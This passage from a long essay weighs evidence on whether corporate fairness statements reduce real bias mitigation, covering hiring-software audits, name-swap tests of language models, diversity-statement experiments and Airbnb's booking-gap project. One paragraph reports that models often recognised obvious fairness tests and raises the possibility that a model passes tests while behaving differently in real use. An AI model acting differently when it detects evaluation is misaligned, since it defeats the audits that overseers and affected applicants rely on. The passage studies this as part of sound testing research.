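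Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 0.80 and a difference too large to attribute to chance in a single test. Running 772 tests will produce some large differences by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction, which left 82 positions, or 10.6%. Almost 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions met the same criteria. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

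The average hid these differences because positions that favoured different groups cancelled each other out. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* explains this with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. As an invented example, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job. The tool passes 50 people from group A and 60 from group B for the warehouse job, and 60 from A and 40 from B for the finance job. Group B's pass rate is 0.67 times group A's for the finance job, but 0.91 times group A's across both jobs, where the tool passes 100 people from B and 110 from A.

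Of these ratios, the ones for each position are the better test of whether pymetrics kept its promise, because the company aimed to remove bias from every model it built and US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to one job at a time. By that standard, the product fell short of the promise in roughly one position in ten. One possible cause is that vendors do most of this testing before release, and the people who later apply for a job may differ from those in the test data.

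The results don't prove that the 82 models were unlawful or that they rejected better candidates, because the researchers had no independent measure of who could do the job. About 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions.

The study also can't show whether the company's commitment made its products better or worse. Without the mitigation step, perhaps 20% of positions would have failed. A vendor without such a commitment might have done worse or about the same, but none has opened its records. Employers who use no software would be another useful comparison. Fabris and colleagues concluded in their survey of the field that nobody yet knows whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than the older methods it replaces.

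### Language models and applicants' names

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to screen applicants. Researchers can run name-swapping tests on these models without the developer's permission.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job advertisements. For each advertisement, they invented four pairs of candidates, identical within each pair except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

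The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured white names. Out of 24,024 pairs, it invited only the white candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. It also favoured men over women by 1.9 points.

None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did so by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues rightly count this as bias too, since the candidates in each pair were equally qualified. The racial gaps are fairly small. If a model invites 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.94. But an employer that screens a million people would treat tens of thousands of them differently because of their names.

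*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found even less evidence of bias. It tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on invented job applications, credit applications and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked cases in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and other groups' names showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any name did.

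The two studies' results differ slightly even on a model they both tested. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by about one point in the first study and was one of five models in the second, where the pooled result was close to zero. The second study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so the choice of profiles may matter. The wording of the request may matter too. Its ranking tests for credit and emergency care also weren't sensitive enough to rule out a small penalty.

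Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models often recognized an obvious fairness test, which matters to anyone testing a company's promise. When all four candidates had the same application and only the names differed, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. A model could therefore pass every obvious test and behave differently in real use. To check for this, the researchers disguised the test by mixing names with applications of varying quality. The models then described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the hiring rankings still showed no significant penalty for any group.

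These tests detect only the direct influence of a name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real US mortgage applications and compared versions from mostly white and mostly minority neighbourhoods. The audit covered four small open models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had favoured Black names more than any other model in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues. Some of the 267,936 requests included a mild warning against bias, and others told the model to ignore demographics when deciding. These instructions didn't reliably reduce racial disparities and sometimes increased them. They also widened the racial gap in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for a refusal, a reason applicants can hardly contest.

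Adding a sentence about fairness to a model's instructions takes about as little effort as publishing one on a website. In this audit, it was about as unreliable as the reminder that Cowgill and colleagues gave to human engineers.

### The missing comparison group

Companies' promises may explain their newer models' results, but the timing alone does not prove it. OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo two months before it signed the White House commitments. Its later models no longer favoured white names, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. At least on this test, it met the standard in OpenAI's Mike and Maria example.

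But models from companies that hadn't signed the White House commitments changed in the same direction. The newer models in the study by Gao and colleagues divide like this:

| Developers | Models from 2024 onwards | Models with no significant racial gap | Largest gap in favour of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | 9 | 4 | 3.0 points |
| Did not sign (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu) | 4 | 0 | 1.6 points |

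All four models without a significant gap came from companies that had signed, but so did the model with the largest gap. If those four results had been assigned at random among the 13 models, all four would have gone to signatories about 18% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence that signing helped. The companies that didn't sign may have made other promises, which would make them a poor example of developers that had made none.

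Differences within one company also weaken the idea that its promises determine its products. Meta released two Llama models four months apart in 2024, under the same White House commitments. The smaller model favoured Black names by 3.0 points and the larger by a negligible 0.2. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in the later stages of training explain the shift since 2023, but they didn't test this. If developers across the industry adopted similar training methods, their models could have changed in similar ways regardless of what each company had published.

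Even a larger table of this kind would be misleading if the companies that make promises differ from the others in other ways, and they probably do. The two best-funded of the 18 hiring vendors were among those that made concrete claims about removing bias. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM partly because of their large investments and market share. Outsiders could examine millions of decisions by pymetrics because the company was unusually willing to share them.

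Closer testing can make a company look worse. Two vendors might each sell software that is biased in 10% of positions. If researchers check 200 positions at the vendor that promised fairness and 20 at the one that promised nothing, they can expect to find 20 biased positions at the first and 2 at the second. Anyone who compared these counts instead of the rates would wrongly conclude that the first vendor's software is more biased. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

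A rich company can afford both a communications team to write principles and engineers to reduce bias, so its products may be fairer than a small rival's even if the principles made no difference. A scandal can also prompt a company both to promise fairness and to improve its products, as may have happened at IBM in 2018.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which companies make a promise. They could recruit hiring-software vendors that had published nothing about fairness and test all their products with the same set of applicants. They would then randomly divide the vendors into four groups. The first would carry on as before. The second would get free help to write and publish a fairness statement. For the third, the researchers would publish each vendor's test results under its name. The fourth would get help with a statement and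 also have its results published. A year later, the researchers would test every product again.

Vendors that only published a statement should improve less than those that carried on as before if the substitution claim is right, and more if statements help. The fourth group would show whether a company that has made a promise reacts better or worse to a bad result. It might react better because it has something to live up to. Some vendors would accept the help and never publish anything, so the researchers should compare all the vendors that were offered help with all those that weren't. Otherwise the keenest companies would select themselves into the group with statements, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

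The small number of vendors is a serious obstacle. Suppose 30% of vendors would normally reduce their bias in a year, and having a statement cuts this to 20%. The study would need about 290 vendors with a statement and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Fabris and colleagues cite a count of only a little over 250 AI tools for human resources on the market.

A study would need fewer companies if it measured how much each vendor's impact ratio changed, not just whether it improved. If the changes had a standard deviation of 0.10, 64 vendors with a statement and 64 without would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.05. Testing whether statements and published tests work better together would take about four times as many vendors for an effect of the same size, so a first study might not be able to answer that question.

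The researchers would need to calculate the ratios for each job, since an average could hide the bias as it did at pymetrics. They would also need to check that the software still identified people who could do the work, or a vendor could get a perfect score by recommending applicants at random. And they would need to hide the test applications among ordinary ones, because a product built on a recent language model might otherwise detect the test.

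## Who is misled by a statement of fairness?

A value statement makes bias mitigation less likely only if it changes what somebody does. Someone who might have complained, sued, tested a product or supported regulation reads the statement, believes the company is already fair, and does nothing, so the company faces less pressure and does less about bias. Researchers have tested the first part of this sequence mostly with statements about workforce diversity, and their findings apply better to some readers of AI principles than to others.

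Diversity statements resemble AI principles in that outsiders usually see them without any related figures. *Show Don't Tell* (2020) reports that in 2017, about 87% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a web page on their commitment to diversity. Only 3% of those, or about 13 companies, reported the demographics of their employees.

### Job applicants

Some applicants from ethnic minorities "whiten" their résumés, for example by using an English first name or leaving out a Black student association. *Whitened résumés* (Kang and colleagues, 2016) studied the practice with interviews, a laboratory experiment and an audit of employers. In the experiment, minority job seekers whitened their résumés less when an employer presented itself as valuing diversity.

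For the audit, the researchers answered 1,600 real job advertisements in 16 US metropolitan areas on behalf of invented applicants. Employers called back 25% of the Black applicants with whitened résumés but 10% of those with unwhitened ones. For Asian applicants, the rates were 21% and 11.5%. Employers with diversity statements didn't discriminate less than the others.

Together, these results suggest how a statement could hurt the people it is meant to attract. Suppose two employers both call back Black applicants at the rates above, and 100 Black people apply to each. If 60 of them whiten their résumés for the first employer, the 100 applicants can expect 19 callbacks in total. The second employer advertises its commitment to diversity, so only 30 whiten their résumés, and the 100 applicants can expect 14 or 15 callbacks. Both employers are equally biased, but the second employer's statement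 has led to four or five fewer callbacks.

This reasoning combines two separate studies. The job seekers in the laboratory didn't send their résumés to the employers in the audit, and Kang and colleagues conclude only that minorities "may be particularly likely" to lose out at such employers. The audit is also better evidence against a large benefit from diversity statements than against a small one, which it could easily have missed.

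*Social identity contingencies*, a related 2008 paper by Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, reported that signs of a company's fairness made Black participants, but not White ones, more trusting of a workplace with few minority employees. FORRT's public database of replications lists one later attempt, which didn't find this effect. That result doesn't overturn the résumé experiment, which measured what people did rather than how much trust they reported, but researchers should repeat that experiment too.

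The closest AI case is an applicant who learns that software will screen her application and that its maker promises fairness. She might then keep her own name on her résumé and not ask for a human review. Keeping her name may not hurt her chances, since recent language models showed little or no bias against Black names in the name-swapping tests. But without a human review, she could lose the job if the software penalises long commutes. Many applicants, however, never find out which vendor's software an employer uses, so the vendor's statement can't reassure them.

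### People who judge a complaint

An applicant who does complain needs other people to believe her. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments on whether a company's diversity policies, training and awards make such complaints less credible. Edelman would call all three symbolic structures.

In the first experiment, 243 White adults in the US read about an invented investment company. Some saw its diversity statement, and the others saw a mission statement with similar wording. Everyone then read a newspaper article about a Black broker who was suing the company for discrimination. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had seen the diversity statement rated the company's treatment of minorities at 4.63, compared with 4.33 for the others. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of people's answers gives an effect size, called *d*, of 0.21. By convention, 0.2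 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The company's promotion record changed fairness ratings much more than its statement did, by 1.37 points compared with 0.30. Participants who saw that the company had promoted 25% of both White and minority employees rated its fairness at 5.25. Those who saw that it had promoted 28% of White employees and 10% of minority employees rated it at 3.88.

When each group was tested separately, the statement had a statistically significant effect only among people who saw no promotion figures. This doesn't prove that figures cancel the effect, because the differences between the groups could be due to chance. But a company that publishes principles without test results leaves its readers in the same position as the people who saw no figures.

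The next four experiments asked about discrimination or the complaint itself:

| Participants | What the company had | Rating with it | Rating without it | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 White male students | Diversity statement and training | 6.85 out of 10 that sex discrimination occurred | 8.53 | 0.92 |
| 55 White men | Award from *Working Mother* magazine | 4.22 out of 7 for the validity of a lawsuit | 4.87 | 0.75 |
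| 66 White men | Managers' training on women's success | 2.57 out of 7 for supporting a lawsuit | 3.23 | 0.49 |
| 150 White adults | Diversity statement | 4.35 out of 7 for the validity of a complaint | 4.79 | 0.39 |

The experiment with 66 men most closely resembles a hiring screen. Participants looked at 20 male and 20 female applicants with matching qualifications, then at a shortlist of seven men and three women. The women's impact ratio was 0.43. Participants were less willing to side with women suing the company if they had read that managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success" than if the course was called "Fostering Employee Success".

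Participants also misremembered the numbers. On average, they recalled about 15 female applicants instead of 20, and 3.5 women on the shortlist instead of 3. Those figures would give an impact ratio of about 0.90, which is above four-fifths. Participants made this mistake whichever course they had read about, so the company's programme can't explain it. People can evidently look at a biased shortlist and remember a fairly reasonable one, which is a good argument for publishing the ratio itself.

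The experiment with the magazine award used a real *New York Times* article about women suing the drug company Novartis. The two versions were identical except that one included a sentence in which a company lawyer mentioned the award. That sentence made the men who read it more doubtful of the women's case, although a jury later found in the women's favour.

These results are suggestive, but the true effects are probably smaller than the table implies. The smallest experiment produced the largest effect, and the effect falls steadily as the samples grow. Chance often produces this pattern, because a small study reaches statistical significance only if its result happens to be large. The experiments also measured different things, which could explain some of the pattern. The best estimate for the effect of a statement alone is 0.39, which comes from the largest of the four experiments and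 the only one that tested just a statement. In that experiment, people who had seen the diversity statement still rated the complaint slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

No independent team appears to have replicated this finding. *It's fair for us* (Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, 2015) found a similar effect among women judging sexism, and *Insidious procedures* (Kirby, Kaiser and Major, 2015) reported that a diversity award can make a company's unfair personnel procedures seem more legitimate, but Kaiser and Major worked on both papers. *Diversity initiatives* (Leslie, Kim and Ye, 2025) reports that such programmes can make an organisation seem fair already and cause a backlash against people who complain, but it reviews existing research and doesn't add a new test.

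A reader can also believe that a company treats minorities well and resent the company for it, rather than feel reassured. *Diversity Initiatives and White Americans' Perceptions of Racial Victimhood* (Kaiser, Dover and colleagues, 2021) found that White participants saw diversity initiatives as harmful to their own group, even when the evidence showed that White people were clearly ahead in the company.

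The findings should apply reasonably well to complaints about hiring software, because these are also complaints of discrimination at work. But hiring software involves two companies, the employer and the vendor. An observer might give the employer the benefit of the doubt because of the vendor's principles, or might decide that those principles are no evidence of how the employer used the software. People may also find it easier or harder to suspect an algorithm of bias than a manager, which these experiments can't determine.

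### Managers

A company's managers also read its value statements. Castilla and Benard (2010), in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, tested how such statements affect bonuses. They recruited 445 people with managerial experience through a US business school and had them read an invented company's core values. Each person then divided $1,000 in bonuses among three employees. Two of them, a man and a woman, had equally good performance reviews, and the third had a weaker one.

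Some participants read company values that stressed merit and fairness in rewards. The others read different values, which changed between experiments. A negative figure below means the woman received the larger bonus.

| Participants | Values at the comparison company | Man's lead where values stressed merit | Man's lead at the comparison company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | Managers' discretion | $46 | −$52 | $98 |
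| 115 | Managers' discretion | $34 | −$47 | $81 |
| 101 | Regular evaluation of staff | $46 | −$2 | $48 |

The man did better whenever the values stressed merit. In the first experiment he got about 12% more than the woman, and male and female participants showed the same pattern.

However, the statement's effect is measured as the difference between the two companies, so it depends heavily on which values the comparison company states. Castilla and Benard suspected that the word "discretion" had made people in the first two experiments worry that the reviews were biased against women, and so give the woman extra. For the third experiment, they wrote a more neutral set of values. The difference fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.161, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time). With only 101 people, the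 experiment could have missed a real effect, but it did not show that stressing merit is worse than publishing a bland statement, which is the comparison that matters most for the substitution claim.

In the first experiment, the statement made no clear difference to how participants rated the man and woman for hiring or promotion. Castilla and Benard had expected a smaller effect there than on bonuses, because colleagues can see who gets promoted but rarely know the size of one another's bonuses. If they are right, a fairness statement is most likely to do harm in decisions that nobody else examines. Many choices in software development are like this, such as which records to drop from a training set. But McNamara's experiment with developers found no harm from reading a code of ethics, and there appears to be no direct replication of the bonus experiments.

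Bonuses could also affect an AI product through its training data. A vendor that trains a hiring model to find people like an employer's best-paid staff would build any bias in their pay into the model. An employer's emphasis on merit could then make its hiring software more biased, even if no engineer had read the company's values.

### Does a good deed excuse a bad one?

Castilla and Benard suggest that a statement about merit may make managers less fair by leading them to feel unbiased and so act on their biases more freely, but they didn't test this explanation. It draws on research into moral licensing, the idea that doing or saying something good makes people feel entitled to a later lapse. The idea may appeal to critics of company principles because it explains how sincere people might write a pledge and then neglect the work of reducing bias.

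In the best-known experiment, by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), some participants first had the chance to pick an outstanding Black or female candidate in an imaginary hiring task. They were then more willing than other participants to say that a second job would suit a White person or a man.

This result failed to replicate. In *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 932 people in the US, after committing to their methods in advance. The effect was close to zero in the scenario about ethnicity (*d* between 0.02 and 0.08) and reversed in the scenario about gender (*d* between −0.50 and −0.38), where people who had first done a good deed were less inclined to prefer a man. In *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (2024), the journal editor Chambers calls this a "resounding non-replication" and notes substantial publication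 bias in the wider literature, meaning that studies that found an effect were more likely to be published. FORRT's record for *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* lists no other replication.

One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, suggested that people may understand the first choice differently now. Participants in 2001 might have felt they were choosing a Black candidate despite her race, while participants twenty years later might feel they were choosing her because of it, and so have less reason to think they had proved their impartiality. If so, moral licensing might still occur in other situations, but it can't be taken for granted as an explanation of what companies do.

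Even a successful replication would have left a gap in the argument. In Monin and Miller's experiment, people did the good deed themselves, whereas the manager who delays a bias test usually had no part in writing the company's principles. For the argument to hold, licensing would have to pass from the company to its employees. The bonus results don't depend on this explanation and could be right for some other reason.

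A statement of fairness may provoke backlash. PsyPost's *Diversity initiatives trigger pro-White hiring bias in conservatives, study reveals* describes an experiment in which a company's diversity message shifted conservative participants' judgements towards a White candidate. They also thought it fairer for the company to hire that candidate when they had seen the message. These participants seem to have reacted against the message rather than become complacent because of it. A company could reduce complacency by publishing its test results, but that might not reduce resentment.

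### Judges

Employers' diversity structures seem to mislead even judges, who should be harder to mislead than questionnaire respondents because they hear evidence from both sides. Edelman and colleagues (2011) studied more than 1,000 federal civil rights decisions from a 35-year period. According to Kaiser and colleagues' summary of the results, judges increasingly treated the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, without asking whether the structures protected anyone.

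In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), a case about the sexual harassment of a lifeguard, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can sometimes avoid liability if the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. Kaiser and colleagues object that the court had no evidence that such procedures work. But the employer must also have taken reasonable care to prevent harassment, so having a written policy is not enough. The city lost because it had never given its policy to the people working on the beach.

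Plaintiffs are less likely to win when the employer has a diversity programme, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*. This could be because judges trust the programmes, but employers with programmes may also discriminate less, hire better lawyers, or settle the cases they expect to lose. Researchers can't assign real lawsuits at random, so they can't easily separate these explanations.

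A web page of AI principles probably wouldn't impress a judge much by itself. Most of the structures in these cases were more substantial, such as grievance procedures. Their closest equivalents in AI are impact assessments, review boards and audit certificates. A vendor that points to 50 completed reviews might persuade a court that it took care, even if none of the reviews compared selection rates. A customer or regulator can also use a company's public promise against it in court by arguing that the promise was deceptive.

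### Investors, customers and voters

Investors may also reward companies for what they say about diversity, even though they have money at stake and analysts to advise them. In *Diversity Washing* (2024), Baker, Larcker and colleagues compared what US listed companies disclosed about diversity with the actual make-up of their workforces. Companies that talked about diversity a lot relative to how diverse they were got better scores from agencies that rate firms on environmental and social issues. They also attracted more money from institutional investors who care about those issues, although they were more likely to be penalized for discrimination.

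The study is observational, so it can't prove that the disclosures attracted the money. Some investors may simply have followed the ratings, in which case the agencies were the ones misled. Others may have expected companies that talked about diversity to improve. But the pattern is worrying for AI because many assessments of AI companies also score what the companies publish. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) has a category for a company that publishes an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how many investors such a pledge attracts.

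In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. That is a good result if the audit was thorough. Because a label implies that somebody outside the company checked the product, the study doesn't show that a company's own promise would be as persuasive.

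A company might also lose customers who find out that its claim was false. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 US adults to imagine a health insurer that covered less than they had hoped. Participants read whether the insurer said it used AI, and then whether it did. An insurer that falsely denied using AI got worse ratings than one that denied it honestly, but falsely claiming to use AI made no difference to the ratings.

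This experiment is useful only as a comparison. It tested claims about using AI, not about using it fairly, and people may forgive a company for exaggerating its technology but not for hiding discrimination. It also measured how people reacted to a false claim after they had all learned the truth, which most applicants rejected by biased software never do.

The most direct evidence that promises can reduce pressure for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less keen on strict government rules when companies adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House commitments on AI, which most of the leading US developers signed, had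 a similar form. But the environmental programmes promised changes in what companies did, and people might reasonably want less regulation if companies are already solving part of the problem. Pollution is also usually easier to measure than bias. The experiments therefore don't establish whether a vague promise of fairness has the same effect.

None of these studies covered employers who buy hiring software, though they are probably the most important readers of a vendor's principles. An employer can demand selection rates before signing a contract and choose another vendor if refused. The Australian survey found that few organisations had assessed a vendor's claims, which suggests that many customers don't use this power, but it doesn't show whether vendors' statements are the reason.

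### From reassurance to inaction

There is fairly good evidence that a statement can make a company look fairer, though most of it concerns employers and their staff. The evidence that people reassured by a statement then support fewer complaints or less regulation also comes mainly from outside technology. These studies provide no evidence that a company then does less about bias because people are demanding less. They measured readers' opinions and decisions, and none followed a company to see whether it cut spending on mitigation.

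The earlier example about incentives, in which mitigation was worthwhile if the chance of exposure was above one third, shows when that last step would matter. Suppose that chance is 40%. With the same costs as before, the company can expect to lose 5 if it only publishes a statement and 3 if it also mitigates, so it mitigates. But if the statement makes complaints slightly less believable and the chance of exposure falls to 30%, the expected loss without mitigation is only 2, so the company leaves the bias alone.

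A fall of the same size would change nothing at many other companies. One that faced an 80% chance of exposure would still mitigate the bias at 70%, and one that faced a 20% chance wouldn't have mitigated it anyway. The modest effects in the diversity experiments could therefore matter a great deal, but only to companies near the threshold. A pledge of fairness could also raise the chance of exposure if it attracts journalists who hope to catch the company breaking it, and a company that had planned to ignore the bias may then find it cheaper to fix it.

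## Can a statement lead to real mitigation?

Some management scholars think companies should be free to promise more than they currently do, because a public promise can lead a company to change its conduct to match. In a few cases, a technology company that had published its values later measured bias or gave up a product. Outside pressure usually came first, so it is hard to say how much the published values contributed.

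### Promises as commitments

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made the best-known version of this argument in their 2013 paper on corporate social responsibility, *CSR as Aspirational Talk*. Aspirational talk is a company's description of itself that doesn't match its present conduct. They argue that this mismatch isn't necessarily bad, since it can stimulate improvement.

The argument starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, and others can hold them to it. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), the same three scholars concede that most corporate statements are weaker than that. "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030" is a promise, while a sentence calling sustainability an integral part of the company's values hardly commits it to anything. But audiences sometimes treat even a vague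 statement as a promise and demand that the company act on it. Lisa Koep heard the same from CSR managers she interviewed in the UK, Ireland and the US. One executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's summary of her study.

The earlier example about incentives shows how such a device would work. A company that publishes a vague statement and faces a 20% chance of exposure can expect to gain 1 if it ignores the bias and to lose 3 if it mitigates, so it ignores the bias. Suppose it promises to publish its impact ratios every year, which raises the chance of exposure to 50%. It can now expect to lose 8 if it ignores the bias, more than the 3 it loses by mitigating, so it mitigates. A company that cared only about these sums would never make the specific promise, because the vague one leaves it better off. But a head of fairness might persuade the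 chief executive to make it in a good year, and product managers would then have to keep it in bad years.

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson takes almost the opposite view, arguing that talk in one direction compensates for action in the other. A company that sets up a council for gender equality, for example, reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the issue, and can then postpone acting on it. This is close to the substitution claim. In *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen deny that this is the general rule, though they accept that it happens. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all declared their support for ending child slavery, yet cheap cocoa from West Africa still depended on child labour.

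Their defence of aspirational talk comes with demanding conditions. Outsiders have to keep up the pressure and take part in the work, and the company has to negotiate with them how long a delay is acceptable and document every step, including failed ones. For AI fairness, documenting every step would mean publishing both the test that found an impact ratio of 0.60 and the one that found 0.81 after the repair. A web page saying that AI should treat everyone fairly has no deadline, gives outsiders no role and reports no steps.

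The theory has more argument than evidence behind it. Christensen and colleagues rely on case studies, such as one of Shell, whose talk of sustainability reportedly drew it into dialogue with its critics and led it to revise some practices. They don't compare these companies with any that kept quiet. The theory is also hard to refute. If a company improves, supporters can credit its talk, and if it doesn't, they can say outsiders didn't press hard enough. Testing the theory would require specifying in advance how much pressure is enough.

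High aspirations can also alienate the employees who are supposed to fulfil them. In *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter examined how employees at an award-winning pioneer of sustainability in the cosmetics business came to see its failure to live up to its words as hypocrisy. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that bold rhetoric attracts employees' attention at first, but that they disengage if the company simply keeps repeating it.

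### Policies that take hold late

Sociologists call it recoupling when an organisation starts to follow a policy that it had kept separate from its practice. Egels-Zandén (2014), *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct*, is one of the few studies to measure this before and after. It covers four Chinese toy factories whose Swedish customers had codes of conduct on workers' rights. Local interviewers spoke to more than 100 workers in 2004 (at nine factories, including these four) and more than 100 in 2009. The interviews were anonymous and took place away from the factories, so that managers couldn't coach the workers.

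| Requirement | Factories in breach, 2004 | Factories in breach, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on working hours | 4 | 4 |
| At most six working days a week | 4 | 0 |
| Health and safety education | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum wage | 3 | 0 |
| Accident and pension insurance | 3 | 2 |
| Correct overtime pay | 2 | 0 |
| Written contracts | 1 | 0 |
| No workers under 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 32 | 21 | 6 |

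This is a big improvement, and some of it was costly. The legal minimum wage rose from about €40 to €100 a month over the same period, and all four factories were paying it by 2009. In 2004, three of the four also deceived inspectors by telling workers what to say and paying them for the right answers, but only one still did so in 2009.

It is much less clear that the codes caused the improvement. Every requirement in the table was also Chinese law, an industry-wide inspection scheme began in 2004, and there were no factories without codes for comparison. The Swedish retailers had picked the original nine factories as the best of their suppliers. Egels-Zandén allows for "accidental" recoupling, in which practice catches up with policy for unrelated reasons. He also reviews a much larger study of 800 Nike suppliers, in which only about 20% improved their compliance over time and 36% got worse.

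His review of earlier research helps in judging AI principles because it describes which policies organisations tend to carry out. They are most likely to ignore general guidelines. They partly follow demands for a procedure, and they are most likely to act on demands for a particular result, especially a measurable one that somebody checks. By that ranking, a principle of fairness is the weakest kind of policy, a compulsory review is better, and a maximum allowed difference between groups is best. A policy can also take effect through a company's own staff, when it hires specialists for show but they take the work seriously, as some of the ethics workers in the interview studies did.

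A study in the review, covering 11 companies and 23 of their suppliers, found that codes of conduct brought some improvement in matters such as safety and minimum wages, but little or none in discrimination. Discrimination in hiring is harder for an inspector to see than a missing fire exit, because it usually becomes visible only when someone compares groups.

### Airbnb's booking gap

Airbnb, the home-rental company, has made that comparison and published the results. It had used the slogan "Belong Anywhere" since 2014. In early 2016, researchers at Harvard reported an experiment in which hosts were 16% less likely to accept fictional guests with distinctively Black names than otherwise identical guests with white names. Black travellers described similar experiences under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, and one of them sued the company that May.

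In the same year, Airbnb commissioned a civil rights audit and began requiring every user to accept a pledge, the Community Commitment, to treat others without bias. Fortune (2022) reports that by 2020 it had removed 1.3 million people for declining the pledge. That is unusually firm enforcement for a value statement, but a host who meant to discriminate could still click "accept". Later changes did more to limit such a host. According to Airbnb (2024), hosts since 2018 have seen guests' profile photos only after accepting the booking, and the company has a permanent anti-discrimination team.

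In 2020, Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in partnership with the civil rights group Color of Change, according to Skift (2022). The project estimates how other users would perceive a guest's race from the guest's first name and photo. It compares, by perceived race, how often guests in the US get a confirmed reservation after clicking "Reserve", which Airbnb calls the booking success rate. For 2021, it used a random sample of 750,000 requests.

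| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | about 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | about 1.4 points |
| Black guests' failure rate divided by white guests' | 1.5 | about 1.4 |

The 94.8% figure comes from People of Color in Tech (2025). The other 2023 figures are estimates based on Airbnb's announcement that it had cut the gap "almost in half".

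The last row shows less progress than Airbnb's headline. Bookings failed less often for guests of every perceived race in 2023, which narrows the gap in percentage points even if Black guests' relative disadvantage stays the same. In 2021 a Black guest was about one and a half times as likely as a white guest to have a booking fail, and in 2023 that ratio was only slightly lower. Still, about 34 more of every 1,000 requests from Black guests succeeded in 2023 than in 2021.

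A company that relied only on the four-fifths rule would have found nothing to fix, because the impact ratio in 2021 was 0.97 and the rule flags only ratios below 0.80. Airbnb's Janaye Ingram still called the difference "unacceptable."

One of the repairs, letting more Airbnb guests use Instant Book, has an obvious mechanism. Instant Book confirms a reservation without waiting for the host's approval, so the host can't turn the guest away because of race. In the terms used for the hiring screen, Airbnb changed the decision rule. It opened the feature to people with no reviews as long as they had verified their identity and had no record of breaking the rules.

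Still, the company measured its own results, and there is no similar platform to compare it with. The pandemic also made travel unusual in 2021, so part of the general rise in success rates may have had nothing to do with Project Lighthouse. People of Color in Tech is wrong to measure progress from the Harvard figure. The 16% was a relative difference between acceptance rates for invented guests (about 42% and 50%), while the 2.7-point gap describes real guests, who may have had long records of good reviews.

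Outside pressure explains the timing of Airbnb's audit better than its slogan does. The company had been telling people for about two years that they could belong anywhere before it commissioned the audit, and it acted within months of the research, the hashtag and the lawsuit. But the pressure of 2016 is a weaker explanation for the company's decision in 2022 to publish an embarrassing number that no outsider could have calculated. By then it met most of the conditions that Christensen and colleagues set, with civil rights groups involved and a public record of what it had found. This is probably the best example in the technology industry for their side of the argument, though it is unclear whether the effort will last. In September 2026, the company's page *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024) was still headed "2024 update", and the latest published rates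 appear to be those for 2023.

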